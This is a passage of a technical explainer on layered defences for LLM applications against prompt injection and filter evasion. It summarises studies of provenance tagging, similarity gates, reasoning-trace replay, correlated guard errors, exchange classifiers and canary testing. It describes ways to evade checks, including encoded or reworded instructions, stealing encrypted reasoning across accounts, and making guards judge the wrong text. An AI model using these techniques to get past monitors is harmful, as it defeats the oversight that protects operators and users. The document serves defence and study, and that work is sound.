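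The tags can cross from one agent to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an injection, stored in a database, that reaches one agent and then the agent coordinating it. Both agents receive the text as tool output, so CaMeL still treats it as untrusted after it has passed through the first agent.

### Labels on every token: Contextual Integrity Verification

CaMeL leaves the model itself unchanged. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes Contextual Integrity Verification, which enforces limits inside the model's computation. It ranks each token by source, from highest to lowest: system, user, tool, document and web. Software adds a cryptographic code, computed with a secret key, that reveals any later change to the token, its rank or its position. Text the model generates takes the lowest rank of anything before it, which applies the second provenance rule to each token.

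The ranks then restrict which positions in the text the model's attention heads may draw on. The design sets the weight of a forbidden connection to exactly zero. Gupta claims as a theorem that if token *p* has a lower rank than token *q*, the model's final internal state at *q* does not depend on *p*. The claim assumes that the key stays secret and nobody has tampered with the server.

Gupta tested the design on Llama-3-8B with two sets of attacks, of 100 and 246 prompts. The design reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 54% in the first set and 48% in the second to zero in both. On harmless tasks, 93.1% of the output tokens matched those of the unprotected model, and the average response time rose from about 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. When Gupta turned off the inheritance of ranks, 3.2% of attacks succeeded, which is modest evidence for the inheritance rule.

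The proof is less convincing than the test results. It requires that a high-ranking position never draw on a low-ranking one, but the published formula instead blocks a position from drawing on text that ranks above it. Under that formula, a reply that follows a web page would have web rank and couldn't draw on the user's question, while system text could draw freely on web text. This may be a notation error that the released code avoids, but a team should check the code before relying on the theorem.

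Correcting the direction would not give designers what they need either. Llama models process text from left to right, so each position draws only on what precedes it. System instructions usually come first, so a web page further down could never have changed the model's internal state at those positions. The damage happens in the reply, which has the lowest rank and may therefore draw on everything, including a planted instruction. The theorem doesn't rule this out. The proof also covers only a model in which every layer applies the mask, but Gupta reports replacing 20 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B.

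None of the 346 attempts succeeded, which is still a good result, although the true success rate on similar prompts could be just under 1%. Gupta acknowledges that the design doesn't address attacks between texts of the same rank, such as one user passage manipulating another. The design also wouldn't help with the heron question, because the user's message is correctly labeled as user text and the model is allowed to read it. Companies that use a commercial model through the provider's interface can't install the design because it requires changes to the model's layers.

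### Checks between agents: ChannelGuard

In some applications, a planner model splits up the task, worker models use tools and saved notes, and a final model writes the answer. *ChannelGuard* places its gate at the handoffs between these models.

The gate splits a text into sentences. A small local model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which the gate uses to compare the sentence with 20 fixed attack phrases. If the highest similarity between any sentence and any phrase is 0.60 or more, the gate blocks the text. If it is between 0.42 and 0.60, the gate passes on only the first two sentences, and if it is below 0.42, the gate passes on everything. The full pipeline also has Claude Sonnet 4.5 score each surviving worker's output five times for safety.

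The researchers claim that the gate gives the same verdict on the same text whichever model runs the agents. This matters because an application's safety can otherwise depend on its provider. When they ran GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure service without the gate, no attack through tools or saved notes succeeded, but Azure's filter accounted for 54 of the 90 safe outcomes. A developer who moved the application to another provider would lose that protection without changing any code. The researchers call this reliance on the provider's filter "borrowed safety".

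The table gives attack success rates without and with the gate. Each figure comes from 30 runs, and an attack counted as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer.

| Attack | GPT-5 on Azure | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's message | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
| Instruction in a tool's output | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Instruction reworded to avoid the list | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |

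The gate blocked all 30 poisoned tool outputs on each of five models, including two Claude models. But only 2 of those 150 attacks had succeeded without it, so in this test the gate mainly blocked attacks that the models and the provider would have stopped anyway. The improvement for GPT-5 in the first row was too small to rule out chance.

The last row shows the main weakness. The researchers prove how far a blocked sentence's numbers must shift before the gate lets it through, but not how hard it is to find a rewording that shifts them that far, and evidently it isn't very hard. An encoded instruction would probably pass too, since it would resemble none of the 20 phrases.

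The claims also assume that the attacker doesn't target the small model or the verifier. Accuracy on 30 mathematics problems didn't change, but this is weak evidence that a support desk would be unaffected, since an innocent customer might well write "ignore my last message". The gate just before the final model, which is the closest to the heron pipeline's release check, blocked nothing at the normal threshold, so its value is unknown.

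*ChannelGuard* is an enforced check, because the application's code applies it and no model can waive it. However, it does not record where text came from, so the gate in front of a worker compares wording in the same way whether the text came from the shop's price list or from a stranger. A shop could combine the gate with a provenance record by running the gate at each handoff and entering its verdicts in the record as one named check among others.

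### Actions and prose

Enforced designs are much better at limiting actions than at limiting harmful prose. A refund has an order number, an amount and a recipient, and the shop can write down which values it allows and where they must come from. It is harder to write such rules for a reply, which can be any sentence.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* has an example that lies between the two. In a dual-LLM agent without tags, an injection makes the quarantined model write a reply that quotes notes it has read, and the plan then sends the reply. The notes leak even though the separation of the two models holds, since the injection adds no tool call. With tags, the monitor can block text derived from the notes from being sent to that recipient.

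Tags don't protect recipients from false claims in a source they are allowed to read. If a customer review on the shop's help page falsely claims that a pump is safe to use without a fuse, the assistant may repeat the claim to another customer, and its tag will correctly identify it as coming from a public review. Software can use the tag to withhold or attribute the claim, but not to detect that it is false.

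For the pond shop, this is a reason to enforce limits on refunds outside the model first. Someone who got past the content checks might still persuade the assistant to discuss a forbidden bird, which would be embarrassing, but they couldn't use the same trick to take money.

### Binding saved text to its conversation

The system also has to keep track of where text came from when the text leaves the pipeline and comes back, as happens with the hidden reasoning of commercial models. Providers hide a model's reasoning notes from users. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that in some modes the provider doesn't store the conversation, so it sends the encrypted notes to the customer's software, which returns them with the next request.

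*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) showed that these encrypted blocks also worked in other sessions, under other accounts and with other models from the same provider. Those models could mistake the blocks for their own earlier reasoning.

Nobody had broken the encryption. It showed that the provider had produced a block and that nobody had altered it, and the providers' systems accepted the block in any conversation on that basis alone. The heron pipeline made a similar mistake when it treated a sentence as cleared for release because it came from the target model.

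The remedy is to bind each block to the place where it belongs. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* proposes a chain of tags, where τₙ is the tag for one step of the conversation and the next is:

τₙ₊₁ = H(user ID ‖ session ID ‖ H(τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes. The symbol ‖ joins values, and the salts are extra values that make the result harder to guess. When a block comes back, the provider recomputes the tag. A block from another user fails because the user ID differs, and a block returned out of order fails because the previous tag differs. Under the proposal, the server also rejects any block that a conversation has already used.

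Binding each block to the full conversation before it would be simpler, but it would break ordinary features such as shortening long sessions, switching to a cheaper model halfway through, and forking a conversation to try two continuations. The chain allows these because each fork inherits the tags up to the point where it splits off.

The formula contains no model name, so it doesn't by itself stop a weaker model from reading a stronger one's notes. To prevent this, a provider has to add the model to the binding. The provider can still allow model switching by discarding the hidden notes at the switch and carrying over only the visible messages, though this may lower the quality of the next answer. Developers who store an agent's notes in their own database can apply the same rule.

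The providers have deployed fixes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the researchers could no longer launch the same attacks after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged their findings, and that OpenAI closed a replay route and strengthened the separation between users, workspaces, organisations and model families.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, confirms that the company strengthened its protections for hidden reasoning. One of the changes closely resembles the proposed chain. According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI's interface now ties reasoning to the messages before it and drops the reasoning if someone edits one of them. In OpenAI's internal tests, an automated attacker recovered reasoning from an earlier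 prompt in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures count recovery by any route the attacker found, so they don't measure the effect of this change alone.

There is less public evidence for the other two companies. Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA* quotes an Anthropic spokesman as saying the company was developing short-term measures, and reports that Google declined to comment. The evidence that the fix works for Google therefore comes mostly from the researchers' failed attempts to repeat their attacks.

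Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's August fixes did not cover compacted conversations, which could still carry hidden reasoning to another model. The security company Xint found the gap and says that OpenAI closed it on 23 October. A compacted conversation is derived text, so it needs the same binding as the blocks that went into it. Alexander Panfilov, who led the August research, told reporters that removing the risk completely would require redesigning the interfaces.

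Application developers can't change a provider's encryption, but they control what they send to the provider. Green warns that a customer who can insert structured data into a chat might insert a reasoning block. The pond shop should accept only plain text from its customers and build the rest of the request in its own code.

Developers should also bind the results that their own tools return. *TRAP* (2026) studies what happens when an agent receives an old tool result again and acts on it as if it were new. In the pond shop, the result might be "refund approved". The researchers tested three protections:

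- Call-ID binding accepts a result only in answer to the call that requested it, so the old approval never reaches the agent.
- A one-shot ticket lets an approval authorise one action, after which the refund service rejects it.
- A world-state epoch is a counter that changes whenever the order changes, so the service rejects an approval given before the latest change.

Each of them eliminated the wrong outcomes in every kind of failure tested. A simpler protection, which ties a result only to the object it concerns, stopped one kind of replay but failed every time the repeated result concerned the same object. Storing only the order number with the approval would therefore keep the shop from refunding the wrong order, but a repeated approval could still make it refund the same order twice.

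## Choosing the checks and combining them

A provenance record ensures that the required checks run on the right text. A designer still has to choose those checks and work out whether a second one will catch what the first misses.

### What a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the pipeline blocks a request if either check flags it. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first check misses 100. The value of the second check depends on how many of those 100 it catches, which its overall miss rate doesn't determine.

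| How the errors relate | Of the 100, the second check also misses | Share of all requests that both miss | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1% | 0 | 2 |
| Partly shared | 60 | 6% | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Identical | 100 | 10% | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth columns are linked by an identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to stacks of safeguards:

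P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With both rates at 0.1, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The last column divides ln P(both miss) by ln g, where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. This measure, from Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), is the number of independent checks, each with miss rate g, that would have the same combined miss rate.

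Even in the middle row, the second check catches 40 of the 100 cases the first one misses. Correlated errors reduce the expected benefit of an extra check, but the check is worthless only if it misses everything the first one misses.

An encoding that neither check can read moves a pipeline towards the bottom row. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 requests arrive in such a cipher and both checks miss them all. Each check also independently misses 40 of the other 940 requests, which adds about 2 joint misses (40 × 40 ÷ 940). Together, the checks miss about 62 requests, or 6%. A third check that can't read the cipher would miss the same 60, while a decoder in front of the first two checks could remove most of the joint misses.

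Whether an encoding has this effect depends on which guards are paired. Both guards that Zhang and colleagues tested failed on true ciphers, so stacking them would have added almost no protection against those. But only one failed on full-width letters.

False alarms accumulate too. If each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, the two together flag between 2% and 4%, depending on how much the alarms overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards and estimated from the separate layers that it would refuse 60% of harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83%. Their harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so the refusal rate on ordinary traffic would be lower. But the estimate was 23 percentage points too low, so a team has to measure false alarms on the whole pipeline.

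### Evidence that models share their mistakes

Yang tested this directly on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of them labeled "block". One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The others were four language model judges, three Claude models and GPT-5.5. Each judge could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time (29 of 560). The fixed patterns missed 13.4%. The patterns and one of those judges both missed 1.3% (7 of 560), close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. When Yang counted review as a miss, any two of the four judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, and the patterns plus one judge were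 equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Yang tried a judge from DeepSeek, and its errors overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the Claude models' errors overlapped with one another. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 looked more independent, partly because that judge flagged 47 of the 560 cases for human review. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a person handles those cases, but 9.8% if nobody does, which also halves the apparent advantage of mixing developers. A team that counts "review" as a catch should therefore make sure someone reads the queue before the action runs.

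A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang added rules about cloud services to the fixed patterns, which cut the patterns' misses by a fifth. Alongside three judges, however, the new rules caught no additional cases, because the judges already caught nearly every case the rules covered.

Sixty-five of the harmful actions contained an encoded or indirect form of a command. Pairs of judges jointly missed these less often than other harmful actions. The judges may have been able to read the disguised commands, or they may have treated the disguise as suspicious. An encoding that defeats two small guards from 2024 will not necessarily defeat two large models from 2026. However, the comparison is based on at most three joint misses per pair, and nobody had designed the disguises to defeat these judges.

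The good result for fixed patterns also calls for caution, because their developers had tuned them on 300 of the cases and added rules when another 630 exposed gaps. On the remaining 189 cases, which covered unfamiliar subjects, the patterns missed 53% of harmful actions. A check that misses half of the harmful actions contributes little, even if its errors are independent. Yang's data also showed no correlation between the patterns and the judges, but this does not establish that they are independent.

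Studies of ordinary question answering also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. A safety pipeline can catch more than a majority vote would by blocking whenever any check flags a problem, but then every check's false alarms also cause blocks.

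*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more in their errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have disclosed no direct relationship between the two models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for high-confidence answers, but its comparison across developers covers only 46 questions. Both studies tested exam questions rather than safety verdicts, so they support Yang's finding but don't make it much more precise.

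Even dissimilar checks tend to fail on the same requests, because some requests are harder to judge. Yang estimated that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed had attackers optimise prompts against each of their seven safeguards in turn, using 100 harmful requests and an older open model. Within the precision of the experiment, no pair of safeguards shared more failures than two runs of the same attack against the unprotected model. Most of the correlation disappeared once they adjusted for the difficulty of each request.

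The stack also depended heavily on one of its seven layers, a guard model. The attack succeeded on 74% of attempts without protection and on 3% with the guard model. One other safeguard reduced the rate to 65%, and the remaining five had no clear effect. The guard model was less effective against a second kind of attack, letting through 19%.

### Choosing the final check

The check that decides whether a reply or an action goes ahead deserves the most thought, because no later layer corrects it.

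| Candidate | Advantage | Main weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target model, in the same conversation | Already has the full context, so the check is cheap | Shares every gap in the target's knowledge and tends to excuse its own work | Raising a warning, never giving an approval |
| Another instance of the target model | Judges the text in a fresh context | Shares the gaps | Checks on meaning, when only one model is available |
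| A model from another developer | May know things the target doesn't | Many errors still coincide, and a second company may receive the data | Checks on meaning, if tests show that it catches different cases |
| A trained classifier | Fast and cheap on a narrow subject | Misses forms that its training lacked | Large volumes of traffic on a fixed subject |
| A fixed rule | Gives the same answer every time, and no wording can persuade it | Misses everything outside the rule | Amounts, recipients, permissions and exact words |

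The fixed rule is the obvious choice for the pond shop's refunds, because a language model would only add errors when comparing amounts and order numbers. A second instance of the target model is a reasonable start for checking the meaning of replies. Yang's results suggest that paying for another developer's model may improve this check only slightly, so the shop should test that model on saved replies before signing a contract.

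If an update weakens the target model's judgement, a judge from another developer keeps working as before. Correlation figures don't capture this advantage. Updates can also arrive unannounced. In Yang's study, an older version of Claude Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches he had sent to the newest one, and he noticed because his software logged the model's name with every call.

### Reading the question and the answer together

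Separate input and output filters can both work as intended and still let a forbidden exchange through. Suppose a customer of the pond shop proposes calling herons, a forbidden topic, "accountants" and later asks what accountants eat. An input filter that reads only the latest message gets a harmless question. The output filter gets only the answer, "mostly fish and frogs", which doesn't mention herons. A classifier that reads the whole exchange has both the answer and the earlier message that shows it is about herons.

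Anthropic moved from one design to the other in its work on classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had an input classifier and a separate output classifier that read the reply as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, called a constitution. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chatbot, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

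*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that replaced the pair because further testing had shown that attackers could spread a request across harmless-looking parts or obtain replies that made sense only when read with the question. The classifier first examines the message alone, then reads the reply together with the message as the model generates it. A scattered request often becomes recognisable when the model starts to reassemble it, and the classifier can stop the reply at that point.

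This classifier was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activations, which takes almost no extra compute. During a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, a small classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

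A simple cascade blocks a request only if both stages flag it, whereas with two independent blockers either one is enough. The cascade therefore produces fewer false refusals but can let more harmful requests through. When two stages each miss 10% of harmful requests, the cascade misses 19% if their errors are independent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and 10% if the errors coincide. A designer can avoid most of the extra misses by making the first stage very sensitive, because its false alarms only trigger a second check. If the first stage misses 1%, the cascade misses about 11%. Blending the scores, as Anthropic did, also lets a confident score from the probe outweigh an uncertain one from the classifier on exchanges that reach the second stage.

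The table lists the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. An attack counts as serious if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, with the first as 100 | Serious attacks found | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
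| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs much less to run. It may also be more robust, but this is less certain because testers found so few serious attacks. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on average, but one or none roughly 12% of the time by chance. Some rounds also used different questions and rewards. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no tester found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions in the required detail.

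Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The improvement over that rebuilt version is modest, and two of the intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

Besides needing little compute, the probe complements the small classifier. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from attack testing, its scores correlated less with the small classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and small classifier together let through fewer attacks than the two classifiers did. The probe and the small classifier had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. Probes can still miss attacks. One that Alotaibi and Ahmed trained on the middle layer of their older model caught 89% of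 plain harmful requests but none of the optimised ones. Companies that use a commercial model through its provider's interface can't add a probe, because they have no access to the model's internal numbers.

### A general model as a guard

Most teams can't train a classifier on the scale of Anthropic's, but they can download a guard model or write instructions for a general one. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) compares these options in a pipeline that anyone can rebuild. The researchers used the same guard to filter both the inputs and the outputs of Qwen3-14B, an open model. They required every guard to be smaller than the target model, as companies do to limit delays and costs. To make the comparison fair, they set each pipeline's threshold so that it refused 15% of the same set of harmless queries.

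The researchers then tried three published kinds of attack on two sets of harmful requests. Most of the existing guard models did poorly, including two generations of Llama Guard. The best was ShieldGemma, which Google built by training its Gemma 2 model further. But the unmodified Gemma 2 did even better when given instructions with a few worked examples. With Gemma 2 as the guard, the most effective of the three attacks never succeeded on the set of unambiguously harmful requests.

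This is encouraging for a team with an unusual rule. No guard model on the market is trained to recognise herons, but the pond shop can write ten example exchanges in an afternoon and give them to a general model. But a 15% refusal rate would drive customers away, so the shop would have to raise the threshold and accept more misses. The comparison doesn't show which guard would be best at a refusal rate the shop could tolerate.

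McKenzie and colleagues also found that an attacker who works on the components one after another can defeat a pipeline that resists ordinary attacks. They recommend making refusals look the same whichever layer produced them, so that an attacker can't tell how far a request got. They also recommend running every stage even after an early one flags the request, because a quick refusal reveals that an early stage produced it. This removes some of the savings from blocking early, so it makes most sense where a single successful attack would do serious harm. They also advise companies to avoid exposing their guard models, or closely related models, for attackers to practise on.

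The researchers deliberately kept the user's message from their output filter, because they thought text that had got past the input filter might also get past a second classifier that read it. Anthropic chose to include the message in its exchange classifier's input. Both arguments are sound, since the message gives a classifier context it needs but also lets an attacker write text aimed at the classifier. A pipeline that can run two checks on the reply could include the message in only one of them, and block the reply if either check flags it.

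### When a guard judges the wrong text

A guard model reads hostile text in the same stream as its own instructions. Kanwat (2026) showed in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* that an attacker can exploit this to make a guard judge a harmless passage instead of the request submitted for review.

This is protocol confusion inside a single check. The pipeline treats the verdict as covering the whole submission, although the guard evaluated only part of it. A provenance record doesn't reveal the error, because the software sent the guard the exact text and received a verdict. A fixed search for "heron" isn't vulnerable to this because it has no instructions for anyone to imitate.

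Kanwat tested several defences on Shieldstral, a small guard model from Mistral. Telling the guard to disregard instructions in the submitted text made no difference, and escaping or fencing off that text helped only slightly. The more serious attempts were these:

- Boundary tokens mark the start and end of the submission with special tokens that no submitted text can produce.
- A structure detector flags any submission that contains something resembling the labels in a guard's prompt.
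- Segment scoring splits the submission at such labels when it arrives, has the guard score each part and the whole, and keeps the highest score.
- Segment training teaches the guard to give the whole submission that highest score in a single reading.

In the last method, the training target for a submission c is max(f₀(c), max f₀(s)), where f₀ is the untrained guard's score and s ranges over the parts of c. The target includes the whole submission's score because parts that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

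The next table shows how often attacked requests got through when the attack patterns had been excluded from training. The last column shows false alarms on harmless documents with a visible structure, such as forms, chat logs and FAQs.

| Defence | Attacked requests that got through | Harmless structured documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| Boundary tokens alone | 76.8% | 6.8% |
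| Structure detector | 23.2% | 58.6% |
| Segment scoring | 23.4% | 9.8% |
| Segment training (two runs) | 0.8% to 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Segment training with boundary tokens | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Boundary tokens had no effect on their own because the guard had never learned what they meant. The detector would work very badly for the pond shop, whose help pages are full of questions and answers. It also missed labels in languages its list didn't cover, as did segment scoring, which relied on the same list.

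Segment training is clearly the best of these, but it has limits. An attacker who could see the guard's scores and keep adjusting the text got past the trained guard on 47 of 50 requests. Adding boundary tokens reduced this to 34, the only test in which they made a clear difference. When Kanwat applied the training to a version of Llama Guard, the guard also became much more likely to flag harmless text that resembled an attack. The training preserves a guard's existing ability to detect harmful requests but doesn't improve it. Shieldstral caught about 47% of them in ordinary tests both before and after training.

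The training target also mattered. Kanwat trained a variant of the guard to reproduce its verdict on the original text and ignore anything attached to it. This variant resisted the attack almost as well as the guard trained on the highest score, but it flagged under 1% of submissions in which harmful text was attached to harmless text. The guard trained on the highest score flagged all of them. Fixing one way of misleading a guard can open another, so a team that retrains a guard should test it against both the original attack and harmful text attached to harmless text.

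Kanwat advises developers never to act on a guard's verdict alone. An action with serious consequences should also have to pass a rule written in ordinary code, and the pipeline should hide the guard's scores from users.

### Which kinds of check complement each other

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, measured what different kinds of check contribute by switching them on and off. Their system, built at Oracle, protects applications in which several agents work together, and it has three groups of checks:

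- Local checks examine what happens inside one agent. They look for planted instructions in the user's message and in tool results, and they ask whether a risky tool call matches what the user wanted.
- Structural checks are ordinary code. They verify that an agent may send a message to a particular recipient, in that format, and that it stays within its permitted functions.
- Semantic checks compare the content of messages between agents with a written description of each agent's role.

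A separate model, Gemma 4, performs the local and semantic checks, so no agent judges its own work. If checks disagree, the strictest verdict applies. The possible verdicts are to block the event, ask the user for confirmation, send the agent a comment so it can correct itself, or allow the event.

The researchers ran the system on six sets of attacks. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, the overall results were as follows.

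| Checks switched on | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Structural only | 26.4% |
| Local only | 7.8% |
| Local and semantic | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.8% |

The local and semantic checks complement each other because they catch different attacks. In one test set, local checks alone cut the success rate of malicious tool use from 44.6% to 15.0%. They had almost no effect on attacks that spread from agent to agent, which still succeeded 23.8% of the time. Adding the semantic checks reduced that to 12.0%. In one example, an agent's task grew from preparing a quiz for one student to reading every student's records. The local and structural checks allowed this request, but the semantic check blocked it because it went beyond the agent's role.

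The structural checks in MAS-Guard contributed little, whereas Yang found that fixed rules were the best check to combine with a model, but the two sets of rules did different jobs. Yang's patterns described dangerous commands and had been improved using many of the test cases. MAS-Guard's structural checks verify routes and formats, and most attacks in the six test sets evidently used permitted routes and correct formats. To be useful, a rule has to cover the way the application is likely to fail as well as differ from the model.

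The average also hides differences in severity because it counts all successful attacks in a test set about equally. A structural rule that stops the database agent from sending email directly may rarely trigger, but it could prevent the worst leak of the year with almost no overhead. Kachuee and colleagues recommend using code wherever code can check a requirement, and their results give no reason to do otherwise.

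They also had each test set's documentation and sample cases when they wrote its role descriptions. An application's owner would have to write equally good descriptions without knowing which attacks to expect. However, their system kept the agents about as useful on harmless tasks as before, which several competing defences failed to do.

The pond shop has only one agent, so it has no messages between agents to check. If it can add another check on its replies, it should review the replies that the existing checks wrongly approved and choose the check that would have caught the most of them.

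## Testing a pipeline for these failures

To find replies that its checks wrongly approve, the pond shop needs test messages whose correct verdict it already knows. Real forbidden content is hard to use because staff may not be allowed to handle it and often disagree about borderline cases. Testers can avoid both problems by using a canary, a harmless marker that stands in for forbidden content. They make a copy of the pipeline and add a rule against the canary to every layer.

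The shop's rule about herons is already harmless, so the shop can use "heron" as its canary, and a bank could add the same rule to its own test copy. An invented word is easier to trace through the logs because it never appears by chance, but it can only test checks on wording because it has no meaning. For the refund tool, the canary can be a dummy order that the rules forbid anyone to refund.

Some guard models recognise only the categories they learned in training and can't take a new rule. Testers can replace such a guard with a simple search for the canary to see how text moves through the pipeline, then test the guard separately on the content it is supposed to stop. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes testing components separately and combining the results, because testing every safeguard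 at once is often impractical.

A canary test that uses a harmless topic, such as herons, gives good evidence of whether each layer receives the right text and approves it for the right reason. Developers don't train models to refuse such topics, so the results are a poor guide to how the pipeline handles dangerous requests.

### The four conditions

The testers write a set of sentences that break the rule in different ways and submit each one in four forms:

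- plain text from the user
- encoded text from the user
- plain text that the target model has repeated
- encoded text that the target model has repeated without decoding it

All four forms go to the same check, normally the one that decides what the customer receives. In the original heron pipeline, the release check would give these results:

| | From the user | Repeated by the model |
|---|---|---|
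| Plain | Caught, because the search finds "heron" | Missed, because the check exempts assistant text |
| Encoded | Missed, because the search doesn't recognise "ureba" | Missed for both reasons |

Deleting the exemption lets the pipeline catch the top-right case but doesn't change the results in the bottom row. A team that tested only encoded, repeated text would see no improvement and might conclude that the fix had failed.

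In the heron pipeline's failure, the model also decoded the word as it repeated it. Testers should run a separate condition for this, in which the model restates the encoded sentence in plain English. They should then submit the restatement to the check twice, once as the assistant's text and once as a user's.

In the first run, every layer should record its verdict but let the text through. Otherwise the input filter will stop the plain sentences and the later checks will never receive them. The tools must be dummies so that no real refunds are issued. A second run with blocking switched on measures what a customer could have obtained.

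For each layer, the log must include the exact text received, its role label, the verdict, and whether the layer examined or skipped the text. It must also include the version of every model, template and parser. The inventory of layers lists which decisions to look for in the log.

### Tracing a miss to its cause

The log suggests a cause for each miss, and the testers can confirm it by resubmitting the text with one thing altered.

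| Log entry | Likely cause | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The layer examined encoded text and allowed it | Reading error | The layer flags the decoded version |
| The layer skipped the text because of its label or an earlier approval | Software trust | The layer flags the same text once the label or approval is gone |
| The layer examined text that the model had repeated and allowed it | Model trust | The layer flags the same characters as a user's text in a new conversation |
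| The layer flagged the text, but the text went out | A fault in the code that acts on verdicts | The code has no branch for that verdict, or another rule overrides it |

If the layer also allows the decoded version, the encoding isn't the problem. The rule itself is too weak, and a decoder won't help.

Model verdicts vary from run to run, so a single changed verdict may be due to chance. Testers should submit both versions several times before they attribute the change to the label or the encoding.

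### A worked example with 200 items

In a hypothetical test, the final check is a model instructed to enforce the heron rule. It receives each of 200 sentences once in every form.

| Form | Sentences caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 190 | 95% |
| Encoded | 150 | 75% |
| Plain, repeated by the model | 170 | 85% |
| Encoded, repeated by the model | 90 | 45% |

Since the same sentences appear in every row, the testers can use McNemar's test to compare each sentence's verdicts across rows. Suppose encoding turned 44 catches into misses and 4 misses into catches, while the other 152 verdicts stayed the same. If encoding made no difference, the 48 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a hundred million tests. Repetition turned 24 catches into misses and 4 misses into catches, which would happen by chance about twice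 in 10,000 tests.

Encoding therefore lowered the check's catch rate by 20 percentage points, and repetition lowered it by 10. If the two effects were additive, the check would have caught 65% of the sentences in the last row. It caught 45%, which is 20 points lower.

To find out how much of that could be chance, the testers score each catch as 1 and each miss as 0, then calculate for every sentence:

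d = (encoded and repeated) − (encoded) − (repeated) + (plain)

The average of d is −0.20, and its uncertainty depends on how much d varies between sentences. In one set of sentence-by-sentence results that fits the table, the 95% interval runs from 12 to 28 points worse than the sum. In that set, the check caught 52 sentences in the first three forms but missed them in the fourth. A test without the fourth form would have counted all 52 as safe.

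Whether the combination is unusually bad also depends on the scale. In plain form, the check caught 19 sentences for every one it missed. Encoding divided those odds by 6.3, and repetition divided them by 3.4. If both divisions applied to the last row, the check would catch 47%, almost exactly the observed rate. Measured in odds, the combination is therefore about as bad as the two separate effects would predict.

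Both calculations are correct. Percentage points are the better guide to whether the pipeline is safe to release, because they measure the share of sentences that get through. But the result on the odds scale is a reason not to claim that encoding and repetition interact in some special way inside the model, since two ordinary weaknesses may be enough to explain the figures.

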